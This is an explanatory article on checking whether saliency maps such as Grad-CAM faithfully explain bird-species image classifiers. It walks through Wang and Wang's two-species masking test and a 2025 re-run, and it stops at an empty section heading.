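# Testing saliency maps on bird classifiers by changing the image and measuring class probabilities

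## What is a faithful saliency map, and why test it on birds?

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score that should show how much it mattered to a classifier's output. People usually view the map as a heat map laid over the photograph, with high scores in red. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) describes such maps as the dominant way of explaining single decisions in computer vision.

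Dozens of methods produce these maps, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same ordering of importance, and 0 means no relation). Some of that disagreement arises because the methods answer slightly different questions, but anyone using a map still needs a way to check it against the classifier.

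Researchers can test whether a saliency map is faithful by blurring or masking the parts of the image it marks as important, running the classifier again, and checking whether the probability of the class changes as the map implies. They have often done this with photographs of birds, which are an awkward case.

### Logits and probabilities

An image classifier is a function from pixels to classes, these days nearly always a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs. Suppose its classes are 200 species of bird. For each photograph the network first computes 200 raw scores, one per species, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

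$$p_t = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{c} e^{y_s}}$$

Here $y_t$ is the logit of class $t$, $c$ is the number of classes and $p_t$ is the probability of class $t$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the 200 probabilities add up to 1.

The denominator contains every logit, so the probability of "albatross" can fall because another species' logit rose, even if the albatross logit stayed the same. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. With only two species, for example, logits of 7 and 5 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0.

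A saliency map explains the score of one class, called the target class. The score can be either the logit or the probability, and whoever computes the map has to choose. Wang and Wang (2022) say in *Why Not Other Classes?* that researchers routinely confuse the two.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

The most important method for the bird tests is gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). These networks pass an image through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps. The numbers in each grid, called activations, record how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. Deeper layers tend to respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the layers after the last convolutional one lose information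 about location. Grad-CAM therefore uses the last convolutional layer, which responds to meaningful patterns and still keeps some information about where they are.

It starts from the logit of the target class, before the softmax. For every activation $A^k_{ij}$ (feature map $k$, row $i$, column $j$) it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit would change if that activation grew slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ positions of a feature map gives that map a single weight:

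$$\alpha_k^t = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by an operation called ReLU:

$$L^t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^t A^k\Big)$$

So a place scores high when patterns that push the logit up are strongly active there. On VGG-16, a standard network that many of these studies use, the map has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 input. The map can pick out the head of a bird that fills the frame, but it is probably too coarse to pick out the ring around the bird's eye.

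Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to discard negative values because they wanted to show what supports the target class, and they expected negative places to belong to other things in the picture. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes spilled beyond the target object and located it less well. But negative values also mark places whose features lower the logit. The same paper uses them to make a "counterfactual" map, which shows the regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the target class. This map is made by flipping the sign of the gradients before applying the ReLU, so it contains the values that the first ReLU discarded, with their signs reversed. Wang and Wang drop the ReLU and keep both signs in one map. Their test on birds needs both because it keeps only the positive or only the negative regions of a map and then measures the probabilities again.

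### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose a classifier's training photographs nearly always showed albatrosses over open sea, so it learned to predict "albatross" whenever the image shows open sea, even with no bird in the picture. For a photograph of an albatross over water, one saliency map might closely follow the bird's outline, while another highlights the waves and leaves the bird dark. The second map is the faithful one, even though most people would call it broken and prefer the first, because it highlights the part of the image that led to the prediction.

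*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the usual terms. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. The map of the bird's outline is plausible but unfaithful. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to images, as does the advice to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Labels drawn by people have the same problem, since they record what the model should have used rather than what it did use.

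This rules out scoring saliency maps by how well they overlap with a box drawn around the object, which had been a popular method. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that a network may recognise cows by the grass or cars by the road, in which case a map that correctly highlights the road scores badly against a box around the car. Gomez and Mouchère make the same complaint. Sarpong and Commey note that a map can also match the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it. Wang and Wang give a similar warning about their own example photograph, which has a person in the top right corner as well as a bird. You can't tell from looking at the photograph whether the person affects the prediction.

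There is evidence that a saliency map can look good and still reveal very little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot after this replacement. On an X-ray from a contest in estimating children's bone age, Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative gradients during backpropagation) produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with completely random weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a bird example from this work, in which the bird's outline stays visible in maps from Gradient × Input, a method that multiplies each pixel value by its gradient, however many layers are randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the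 Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same result for another bird with a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. In cases like these, the outline comes from the photograph and depends little on the network.

The verdicts on particular methods are less settled than the general worry. Sarpong and Commey list Gradient × Input as passing the randomization check, but it seems to do badly on that check in the bird example. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed tasks on which Guided Backprop did as well as plain gradients under a modified version of the check. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the weights somehow, but not that it marks the right places.

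### Testing a map by changing the image

A saliency map implies predictions, which allow a more direct test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about birds. If the bird's head has a high score, covering it should lower the output for the target class. Covering a branch with a score near zero should change the output little, and covering a patch of plumage with a negative score should raise it.

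The procedure began as a way of making maps. Zeiler and Fergus slid a patch over an image and recorded how the classification score dropped when the patch hid the relevant object. Selvaraju and colleagues later used occlusion results as the reference for judging Grad-CAM. They masked regions of 2,510 photographs and measured the change in the network's output. The rank correlation between this change and a region's Grad-CAM score was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backprop. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than Guided Backprop. That may be true, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so Grad-CAM and masking often rank the regions of a photograph quite differently.

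Samek and colleagues, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), turned masking into a way to score saliency maps. They overwrote 9 × 9 pixel blocks with random values in the map's order of importance, then compared the effect with overwriting blocks in random order. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion curves, which most later work uses. The deletion curve tracks the class probability as pixels are removed from the image, and the insertion curve tracks it as they are restored, both starting with the most important pixels.

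All of these tests rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasing parts of an input makes sense as a test only if the parts contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. A half-masked bird may also resemble nothing in the training photographs, which could make the network's response erratic.

The tests also measure different things. Sarpong and Commey write that researchers have measured faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways". One test in their survey measures how much the output drops after the top-scoring features are removed. Another checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference image. A third measures infidelity, the average squared gap between the change predicted from the map under random perturbations and the change that occurs. In a fourth, which takes a lot of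 computation, researchers delete the marked pixels from the whole dataset, train a new network on what is left and see how much accuracy it loses. A map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Gomez and Mouchère ran a set of such measures on 100 test images and found only limited agreement between them. Calling a map faithful therefore doesn't mean much unless the reader knows which test was used.

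### Two hundred kinds of bird

The photographs in the bird tests come mostly from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe the collection in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They gathered the photographs through Flickr searches and filtered them with the help of paid online workers. Each photograph comes with a box around the bird, 312 yes-or-no attributes such as the colour of the belly, and the positions of 15 body parts, each the median of five workers' clicks. Kibria and Lafond (2026) note in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* that the collection also includes segmentation masks, which separate the bird from the background pixel by pixel.

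These annotations make it easy to measure how much of a map falls on the bird or near its beak. On their own, such figures measure how plausible a map is, so Kibria and Lafond report them separately from their masking tests and use the word "faithfulness" only for those tests.

Caltech warns on the dataset's download page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which most vision networks, including the ones Wang and Wang tested, are first trained. This overlap could inflate a network's accuracy on birds. It probably matters less for saliency maps, since a map is supposed to describe whatever the network has learned, however it learned it.

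Birds are awkward subjects for saliency maps because they are so alike. All 200 species have the same basic parts, and Wah and colleagues remark that some pairs, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. The photograph Selvaraju and colleagues used to demonstrate Grad-CAM shows a cat and a dog in different places, so the map for "cat" highlights the cat and the map for "dog" highlights the dog. But a bird photograph usually contains only one animal, and the evidence for both of the leading species comes from it. Wang and Wang found that ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two most probable species look very similar. In their opening example, the maps for black-footed albatross and northern fulmar both cover the bird.

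A toy calculation shows why that is a problem. Suppose a classifier distinguishes only these two species, the bird's body adds 5 to both logits, and the bill adds 2 to the fulmar logit alone. The logits are then 7 for fulmar and 5 for albatross, which gives fulmar a probability of 0.88. A map of the fulmar logit gives the body a score of 5 and the bill a score of 2, so the body appears brighter. Removing the body lowers the logits to 2 and 0 but leaves the probability of fulmar at 0.88. Removing only the bill makes both logits 5, and the probability falls to 0.50.

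The map in this example is correct, since most of the fulmar logit does come from the body. But the body did not help decide between the two species, and someone looking at the photograph is probably asking what did. Wang and Wang cite work in philosophy and psychology which holds that people who ask why a thing belongs to one class usually mean why that class and not another. That question calls for a contrastive map, which shows what favours one class over others. For fulmar over albatross, it would give the body 0 and the bill 2.

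## How does the two-species probability test work?

Wang and Wang designed their test to check whether a saliency map shows what separates two similar species or only where the bird is. They ran it on birds and four other collections of similar-looking classes. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the bird part with their own code.

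### The procedure

The classifier is a VGG-16 that Wang and Wang fine-tuned (trained further) on the bird photographs in CUB-200-2011. For each photograph, the test goes as follows.

1. Run the classifier and note the two species with the highest probabilities, here called the leader and the runner-up. Leave the photograph out unless the runner-up's probability is above 0.1.
2. Compute a saliency map for each of the two species, without the ReLU, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation (a smooth blending between neighbouring cells).
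3. Take one of the two maps and keep only the pixels with positive scores. Replace all the others with a blurred version of the photograph, with zeros, or with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Run the classifier on the altered photograph and compute the relative probability of the species that the map explains.
5. Do the same again, this time keeping only the pixels with negative scores.

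The result is an average over all the photographs that passed the threshold. For the leader, $t_1$, it is

$$\bar{p}_{t_1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{y_{t_1}}}{e^{y_{t_1}} + e^{y_{t_2}}}\right]$$

where $y_{t_1}$ and $y_{t_2}$ are the logits of the leader and the runner-up, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over photographs. For the runner-up, $y_{t_2}$ goes on top instead. This relative probability is the target species' share of whatever probability the two species hold between them, so "share" will do as a short name for it.

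The positive regions of a map should favour its target species, so keeping only those regions should raise the target's share of the probability, and keeping only the negative regions should lower it. Each photograph has two maps, and each map is cut in these two ways, so a method gets four scores for each kind of replacement.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{y_{t_1}}$ shows that the share depends only on the gap between the two logits:

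$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y_{t_1} - y_{t_2})}}$$

If one species' logit is 1 higher than the other's, its share of their combined probability is 0.73. The other 198 logits don't affect this share. This makes it useful for asking why the classifier chose one species over the other, but it can hide a drop in both probabilities. Suppose an altered photograph left the fulmar with a probability of 0.03 and the albatross with 0.01, while a sparrow species took most of the rest. The fulmar's share would still be 0.75, although the classifier would no longer favour either seabird.

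Wang and Wang chose the threshold of 0.1 so that the leader would not be too dominant. The leader's share therefore starts between 0.5 and 0.9 in every photograph, and the runner-up's between 0.1 and 0.5. Both can rise or fall, but the runner-up has much more room to rise, so comparing a gain for one with a gain for the other makes little sense.

The test does not use the dataset's species labels. It takes both species from the classifier's own ranking and counts misclassified photographs the same as any others, which is appropriate for a test of faithfulness.

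The test also ignores the size of the scores. Every pixel with a positive score stays in the photograph, whether its score is just above zero or the highest on the map. The test therefore checks where a map divides positive from negative scores, whereas a deletion curve checks the order in which the map ranks the regions.

A map of a logit can correctly show which regions are positive and still not help in this test. Suppose the bird in the earlier toy example also has a wing. The body adds 5 to both logits, the bill adds 2 to the fulmar logit and 0.5 to the albatross logit, and the wing adds 0.5 to the fulmar logit and 1 to the albatross logit. The logits are then 7.5 for fulmar and 6.5 for albatross, which gives the albatross a share of 0.27. Every part of the bird raises the albatross logit, so an accurate map of that logit is positive all over the bird. Keeping the positive regions therefore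 keeps the whole bird, and the share stays at 0.27.

A contrastive map of albatross against fulmar would give the wing 0.5, the body 0 and the bill −1.5. Keeping only the wing raises the albatross's share to 0.62, and keeping only the bill lowers it to 0.18. Both maps are accurate, but only the contrastive one produces the changes the test is designed to detect.

### The albatross and the fulmar

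Wang and Wang open their paper with one photograph from the bird collection, labelled as a black-footed albatross. Their classifier gives northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. They computed an ordinary and a contrastive Grad-CAM map for each of these two species. The contrastive version starts from the class probability instead of the logit, which brings the other species' logits into the calculation. For each map, they then blurred the parts of the photograph where the map was negative and ran the classifier again.

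| What the classifier saw | Probability of albatross | Probability of fulmar |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.221 | 0.731 |
| Negative regions of ordinary albatross map blurred | 0.013 | 0.953 |
| Negative regions of ordinary fulmar map blurred | 0.041 | 0.952 |
| Negative regions of contrastive albatross map blurred | 0.835 | 0.002 |
| Negative regions of contrastive fulmar map blurred | 0.002 | 0.962 |

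These are class probabilities over all 200 species, not shares. The rows assume that the figure puts the albatross map before the fulmar map under both methods. For the contrastive maps, only this order makes sense of the numbers. For the ordinary maps, it fits Wang and Wang's remark that the albatross probability drops in the figure's second column. If the ordinary maps were in the reverse order, the albatross probability would fall to 0.041 instead of 0.013, still far below 0.221.

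Blurring the regions that count against the albatross should have raised its probability or, in Wang and Wang's more cautious version, at least not lowered it much. But when the regions came from the ordinary map, the albatross's probability fell almost to zero. Wang and Wang attribute this to most of the bird's features mattering to both species, but more to the fulmar. The ordinary albatross map is positive over the bird, so the blur falls mostly elsewhere, and the features left unblurred favour the fulmar.

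The two ordinary maps look alike, so blurring the negative regions of either one has nearly the same effect, and the fulmar's probability ends at about 0.95 both times. The test counts this as a success for the fulmar map and a failure for the albatross map, although the classifier probably received almost the same image in both cases. With the contrastive maps, the species with the higher probability changes depending on which species the map explains.

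When we convert the table into shares, the albatross starts at 0.23, drops to 0.01 with the ordinary albatross map, and rises to 0.998 with the contrastive one. The 0.998 share overstates the classifier's confidence in the albatross, whose class probability is only 0.835. Species other than the two seabirds hold about 0.16 of the probability after the blur, up from about 0.05 before it.

Eriksson and colleagues say the photograph in this figure is mislabeled. They list this among the paper's minor mistakes and don't give the correct label. The numbers don't depend on the label, but the example may not be a case of the classifier mistaking an albatross for a fulmar.

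### Results on birds, in 2022 and 2025

One photograph chosen to open a paper is weak evidence of how the maps behave in general. The next table gives the averages over all qualifying bird photographs, for Grad-CAM with blur as the replacement. The 2022 columns are from Wang and Wang, and the 2025 columns are from Eriksson and colleagues.

| Target species | Regions kept | 2022, ordinary | 2022, contrastive | 2025, ordinary | 2025, contrastive |
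|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | All (start) | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Leader | Positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Leader | Negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up | All (start) | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Runner-up | Positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Runner-up | Negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

As expected, keeping the positive regions of a contrastive map raises the target's share and keeping the negative regions lowers it, for both species and in both runs. The changes are also large. When only the positive regions of its own map are left in the photograph, the runner-up goes from much less probable than the other species to much more probable.

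Ordinary Grad-CAM does reasonably well on the leader. Keeping the map's positive regions raises the leader's share by only about 0.04, but keeping its negative regions lowers the share below one half. The map does badly on the runner-up. In 2022, keeping the positive regions raised the runner-up's average share from 0.290 to 0.406, and keeping the negative regions raised it to 0.418. The regions that supposedly count against the species helped it slightly more than those that supposedly support it, and reversing the sign of every score in the maps would have barely changed these averages.

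In 2025 the two figures were in the right order, 0.461 and 0.402, but the second is still well above the starting value of 0.288. Removing almost anything from a photograph may reduce the leading species' advantage. Neither results table includes a control in which the experimenters kept randomly placed regions of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of a change is due to the map.

In the albatross example, keeping the positive regions of the runner-up's ordinary map cut the runner-up's share from 0.23 to 0.01. On average, though, the same operation raises that share, from 0.29 to 0.41 in Wang and Wang's own run. So blurring the negative regions of an ordinary map doesn't generally lower the runner-up's share. The averages instead show the other weakness, that the runner-up's share rises whichever regions are kept.

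The contrastive columns also contain less independent information than four numbers would suggest. The two shares always add up to 1, so when the photograph keeps only the negative regions of the leader's contrastive map, the leader's share of 0.248 means that the runner-up has 0.752. Keeping the positive regions of the runner-up's contrastive map gives the runner-up nearly the same share, 0.776, probably because one map is positive roughly where the other is negative. Wang and Wang comment that the two maps look complementary. They add that this need not be so, and that it happens because these two species dominate all the others.

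Wang and Wang ran the same test on photographs of aircraft, food, flowers and cars. In all four collections, as with birds, keeping the negative regions of the runner-up's ordinary map always raised its share. But keeping the positive regions worked much better than it does on birds. With Grad-CAM and blur, the runner-up's share rose from about 0.3 to 0.617 for aircraft, 0.669 for food, 0.539 for flowers and 0.552 for cars, compared with 0.406 for birds. Contrastive maps reached 0.805 to 0.888 on these collections and 0.776 on birds. The difference between the two kinds of map is therefore largest for birds, at 0.37, and ranges from 0.21 to 0.28 for the others. This fits the idea that similar bird species share most of their evidence, though the five fine-tuned networks may differ in other ways too.

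Replacing pixels with zeros or channel means gave almost the same results as blurring them. For Grad-CAM on birds, switching between these replacements changed each average by less than 0.03 in both runs.

### Other ways of making the maps

Both teams also tested Linear Approximation, which skips Grad-CAM's averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the products at each position. The starting shares and the blur replacement are the same as before.

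| Target species | Regions kept | 2022, ordinary | 2022, contrastive | 2025, ordinary | 2025, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Positive | 0.753 | 0.820 | 0.695 | 0.789 |
| Leader | Negative | 0.447 | 0.280 | 0.419 | 0.274 |
| Runner-up | Positive | 0.450 | 0.749 | 0.560 | 0.738 |
| Runner-up | Negative | 0.417 | 0.178 | 0.390 | 0.211 |

Eriksson and colleagues describe their results as very similar to the original ones, with the same patterns. That is fair for the contrastive maps, but the results for ordinary Linear Approximation agree less closely. In 2022, keeping the positive regions of the leader's map raised the leader's share from 0.710 to 0.753. In 2025 it lowered the share from 0.712 to 0.695, and the share fell further with the other two replacements. The runner-up's score for positive regions differs by 0.11 between the runs. The same kind of map does better in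 both runs, but an ordinary map can go from meeting the expectation to missing it when another team trains the network and adjusts the procedure.

The re-run added a third method, XGrad-CAM, which resembles Grad-CAM but averages a feature map's gradients with more weight on the places where the map is active. Its contrastive version scored 0.847 for the leader and 0.785 for the runner-up with positive regions kept, and 0.248 and 0.169 with negative regions kept. It did slightly better than contrastive Grad-CAM in the same run on three of those four scores. Like the other ordinary methods, ordinary XGrad-CAM did poorly on the runner-up, whose share rose to 0.393 when only the negative regions remained.

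Eriksson and colleagues wanted to include a fourth method, FullGrad, but could not. FullGrad normally takes absolute values, which leaves no negative scores. When they removed that step, the maps for the bird photographs were negative everywhere. The test doesn't work when all the scores have the same sign, because one of the two cuts keeps the whole photograph and the other keeps none of it. Rescaling the scores produced maps that looked sensible, but this required assuming that positive and negative contributions were evenly spread.

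### Altering the same number of pixels

When the cut is at zero, the number of pixels replaced depends on the map. Suppose an ordinary map is positive over 80% of a photograph and a contrastive map over 40%. Keeping only the positive regions then replaces 20% of the photograph for the ordinary map and 60% for the contrastive map. If the class probabilities shift more for the contrastive map, the reason might be that it chose better regions or that more of the photograph was replaced.

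Eriksson and colleagues removed this difference by altering equal numbers of pixels for the ordinary and the contrastive method. They credit the idea to an appendix of the original paper, and they judge that it had a minor effect on the results. The drawback is that two maps with different amounts of positive area can't both be cut at exactly zero, so at least one loses some pixels with positive scores or keeps some with negative scores.

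For Grad-CAM with blur, the contrastive map's advantage was smaller in 2025 than in 2022 on three of the four scores. It shrank most clearly for the runner-up species with positive regions kept, from 0.37 to 0.30. For the leading species with positive regions kept, it grew from 0.09 to 0.11. Equal pixel counts could explain some of the shrinkage, but the re-run also used a newly trained network, and the published results don't separate the two causes. Most of the advantage remained with equal pixel counts, so a difference in how much of the image was blurred can't be the main reason for it.

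### What the re-run could not match

The heatmaps in the re-run only partly matched the originals. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed that ordinary maps for the two most probable species looked much the same and differed mainly in intensity, while the contrastive maps for those species were almost complementary. However, the sizes of the positive and negative areas were very different from those in the original pictures. Eriksson and colleagues report that, according to the original appendix, ordinary maps have much larger positive than negative areas, but every ordinary Grad-CAM map shown in the re-run had much larger negative areas.

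They suspect the discrepancy comes from how the two teams drew the maps, but they cannot confirm this because the original paper does not explain its drawing procedure. They laid the enlarged map over the photograph at half opacity, with a colour scale running from blue through white to red and centred on zero. A different colour scale could change how a map looks, but not which pixels have negative scores. If the original statement about areas is based on the scores themselves, the discrepancy must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the networks.

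The two networks also differed on which photographs were hard to decide, although their average starting shares were close, at 0.710 and 0.712. Eriksson and colleagues could not use the photographs from the original figure because their network gave the runner-up a probability of 0.1 or less for them. They picked new ones at random from those that passed, to avoid showing only flattering cases. Wang and Wang give no margin of uncertainty for their averages, on the grounds that they included every qualifying photograph. That covers the choice of photographs, but retraining the network changes both the maps and the set of photographs that qualify. The re-run gives a rough estimate of this effect. For contrastive Grad-CAM with blur, it is at most about 0.06 on any score, including the effect of the equal pixel counts.

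Some of the mismatch may come from missing information. On the checklist that accompanies their paper, Wang and Wang answered "No" to the questions about providing code, specifying all the training details and reporting error bars. They don't state in the paper which data they used for fine-tuning, and they name the network only as VGG-16. Eriksson and colleagues found some of the code for fine-tuning VGG-16 on the birds in Wang and Wang's public repository, and learned from it that the network was the variant with batch normalization. This variant has extra layers that rescale the activations, and it gives different results from plain VGG-16.

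Eriksson and colleagues used the repository as a guide and fine-tuned their network for 200 passes through the dataset's official training photographs, at a learning rate of 0.001. They published all their code. Borrowing the settings makes the re-run a little less independent, but it still guards against a programming error in the original work because they wrote new code for the test itself.

The errors they found in the paper's mathematics concern a separate experiment on ImageNet and do not affect the bird test. For the ImageNet experiment, the paper gives a faulty equation for limiting the change to each pixel and states the limit as 0.001, but Wang and Wang used 0.003.

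### Photographs without a close runner-up

All these results come from photographs where the species the classifier ranked second had a probability of at least 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues also ran the test on the excluded photographs. The second-ranked species had an average probability of only 0.01 in those, so they scored only the top-ranked species, using Grad-CAM.

The leading species started with a share of 0.985. With blur as the replacement, keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 for the ordinary map and 0.979 for the contrastive one. Keeping the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351. The contrastive map no longer had an advantage on positive regions, and its advantage on negative regions had shrunk from 0.157 to 0.091. The comparison of positive regions was unlikely to show much, because a share of 0.985 has almost no room to rise. But Eriksson and colleagues also saw no difference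 by eye between ordinary and contrastive maps when the runner-up's probability was close to zero.

They attribute this to the lack of a plausible second species. In such photographs, the second most likely species often has a probability below 0.001, much closer to the third species' probability than to the first's. The contrastive map then compares the most likely species with many unlikely ones, whose contributions tend to cancel out, leaving a map close to the ordinary one.

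Eriksson and colleagues argue that a contrastive map would help with misclassified photographs, even confidently misclassified ones, by comparing the species the classifier chose with the correct one. The two-species test covers such a photograph only if the correct species is the runner-up and has a probability above 0.1, so its averages exclude confident mistakes.

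## When should the probability rise or fall?

A map can describe the classifier accurately and still fail the two-species test. In this test, a species' share should rise when the photograph keeps only the regions that are positive for it, and fall when the photograph keeps only the negative ones. This assumes that the map explains the same quantity that the test measures, and that the parts of the bird contribute independently. It also assumes that the probability isn't already too close to 0 or 1 to change much, and that removing parts of the photograph doesn't push the share in one direction regardless of which parts are removed.

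### Albatross, fulmar and sparrow

Suppose a classifier has only three species. In one photograph, the bird's body adds 4 to both the albatross and fulmar logits, the bill adds 2 to the fulmar logit, and the wing adds 1 to the albatross logit. The sparrow logit stays at 0. Removing a part subtracts exactly what it added, so this is a nearly ideal case for a masking test.

| Part removed | Albatross logit | Fulmar logit | Probability of albatross | Albatross's share against fulmar |
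|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 0.268 | 0.269 |
| Bill | 5 | 4 | 0.727 | 0.731 |
| Body | 1 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| Wing | 4 | 6 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

An accurate map of the albatross logit gives the body 4, the wing 1 and the bill 0, which matches the logit column exactly but not the probabilities. Removing the bill raises the albatross's probability from 0.27 to 0.73, although the bill's score is 0, because the fulmar logit drops while the albatross logit stays the same. Removing the body, the albatross's largest support, lowers the probability by only about 0.02 and leaves the share unchanged, because the fulmar logit falls by the same amount. Only removing the wing changes all three measures as the map implies.

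The effect of removing the body also depends on how many other species there are. Removing it raises the sparrow's probability from 0.002 to 0.09, although the sparrow's logit is still 0. If 198 other species with logits of 0 took the sparrow's place, removing the body would cut the albatross's probability from 0.20 to 0.01, but its share against the fulmar would still be 0.27. A deletion curve would therefore drop steeply, because it follows the class probability, while the result of the two-species test would not change.

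The logit measures how much evidence the classifier found for an albatross. The class probability compares that evidence with the evidence for every other species, and the share compares it with the evidence for the fulmar only. If a map is meant to explain one of these quantities and the test measures another, a mismatch doesn't count against the map.

Wang and Wang similarly note that, in a linear model, raising a feature's weight by the same amount for every class doesn't change the prediction but raises that feature's score in every class's map. Suppose the body added 14, 14 and 10 to the three logits instead of 4, 4 and 0. An accurate albatross map would then give the body 14, but the probabilities in the table would stay the same, whichever part is missing. A test that measures only probabilities therefore can't distinguish these two classifiers, even though their correct logit maps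 differ.

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes a case of one class lowering another's probability. The map comes from running a classifier on many partly masked copies of an image and recording the score for "dog" each time. One cell of the image contains features of a cat. Because the classifier ends in a softmax, the dog score is lower than usual whenever that cell is visible, so the cell gets a low score on the dog map. A map of the dog logit might not mark that cell as evidence against a dog.

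### Parts that can replace each other

In a variant of the example, the fulmar logit gains the same 2 whether the classifier detects a fulmar's bill, its tail or both. Covering only one of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the classifier still detects the other. Covering both raises the albatross probability from 0.27 to 0.73. A map that marks both parts as important is therefore right, but a test that removes one part at a time will make neither seem to matter.

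*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives a minimal example, a network with two inputs, both set to 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero at that point, so gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM can miss the same features as the masking test. Sarpong and Commey call this saturation, meaning that the output barely responds to small changes in a feature near the actual input but does respond to larger ones. A map and a test could therefore both wrongly indicate that a part is unimportant.

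*TempShap* (2026), a paper on forecasting from time series, measures the problem in an experiment where the target depends on two equally noisy copies of one signal and six other features are pure noise. Removing one feature at a time credited the pair with only about half of the performance the model lost when both copies were removed together. The shortfall disappeared when the two features were only weakly correlated.

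It is not obvious what a map should show when either of two features is enough for the same output. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) argues that it should mark both. In its example, the features are two patches in an image, and either one alone gives exactly the same output. Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the output, tends to mark only one patch. That patch is enough, but someone who relies on the map won't learn that the other would be too. The same paper warns against giving a method much credit for marking both patches if it also marks features that have no effect.

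*TempShap* notes that deleting successive batches of features shows whether a ranking has left substitutes in place. If a classifier can recognize a bird from either its bill or its tail, a map that ranks both near the top will produce a sharp drop in the class probability once both are removed, while a map that marks only the bill will not produce that drop until the tail is removed later.

The two-species test also removes many parts together, but the result depends on whether the map is positive or negative on each part. If the fulmar map is positive on both the bill and the tail, keeping only the negative regions removes both, and the fulmar's share falls as expected. But if the gradient is close to zero, small leftover values could make the map slightly negative on the tail. The test then keeps the tail, and the fulmar's share doesn't fall.

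Bird species probably have a lot of this redundancy. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) has it by construction. Its computer-drawn birds belong to 50 species, chosen from 2,592 possible combinations of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because so few combinations are used, a classifier can often identify a species from some of its parts, and several different sets of parts may each be enough.

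### Parts that count only together

Removing two parts together can also lower the logit by less than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Suppose the fulmar logit gains 2 only when the classifier detects a fulmar's bill on a pale head. Removing the bill, the head, or both then lowers the logit by 2. No pair of fixed scores for the bill and the head can predict all three results by addition. A map that gives each part 1 correctly predicts the drop from removing both, but it predicts a drop of only 1 from removing either part alone. Giving each part 2 corrects the single removals but predicts a drop of 4 from removing both.

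When parts work together or are redundant, the effect of one depends on what else is visible. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) uses this dependence to distinguish the two cases. Its example of features that work together is the product of two inputs, $Y = X_1X_2$. If both inputs start at zero, adding the first changes nothing and adding the second produces the whole effect. If the inputs are redundant, only the first one added contributes.

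This is a problem for any test based on a ranking. Suppose the wing adds 1 on its own, while the bill and head add 2 together but nothing separately. If you can show the classifier only one part, the wing is the best choice. If you can show it two, the bill and head are best. No ranking can start with the wing and also have the bill and head as its top two. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) examines when the ranking with the best insertion curve also gives the best set of features at every size. That ranking would do so if the features' contributions simply added up, an assumption made in much of the literature on these maps.

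One of the tests by Hesse and colleagues removes a single body part at a time. This assumes that the classifier processes each part individually, and they acknowledge that it may not. They argue that most existing maps give each feature its own score anyway, so testing anything more complicated isn't yet sensible. That seems fair for comparing maps with one another, but a map's low score on the test may reflect the limits of giving each part a single score rather than a flaw in the method that made the map.

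### Probabilities near 0 and 1

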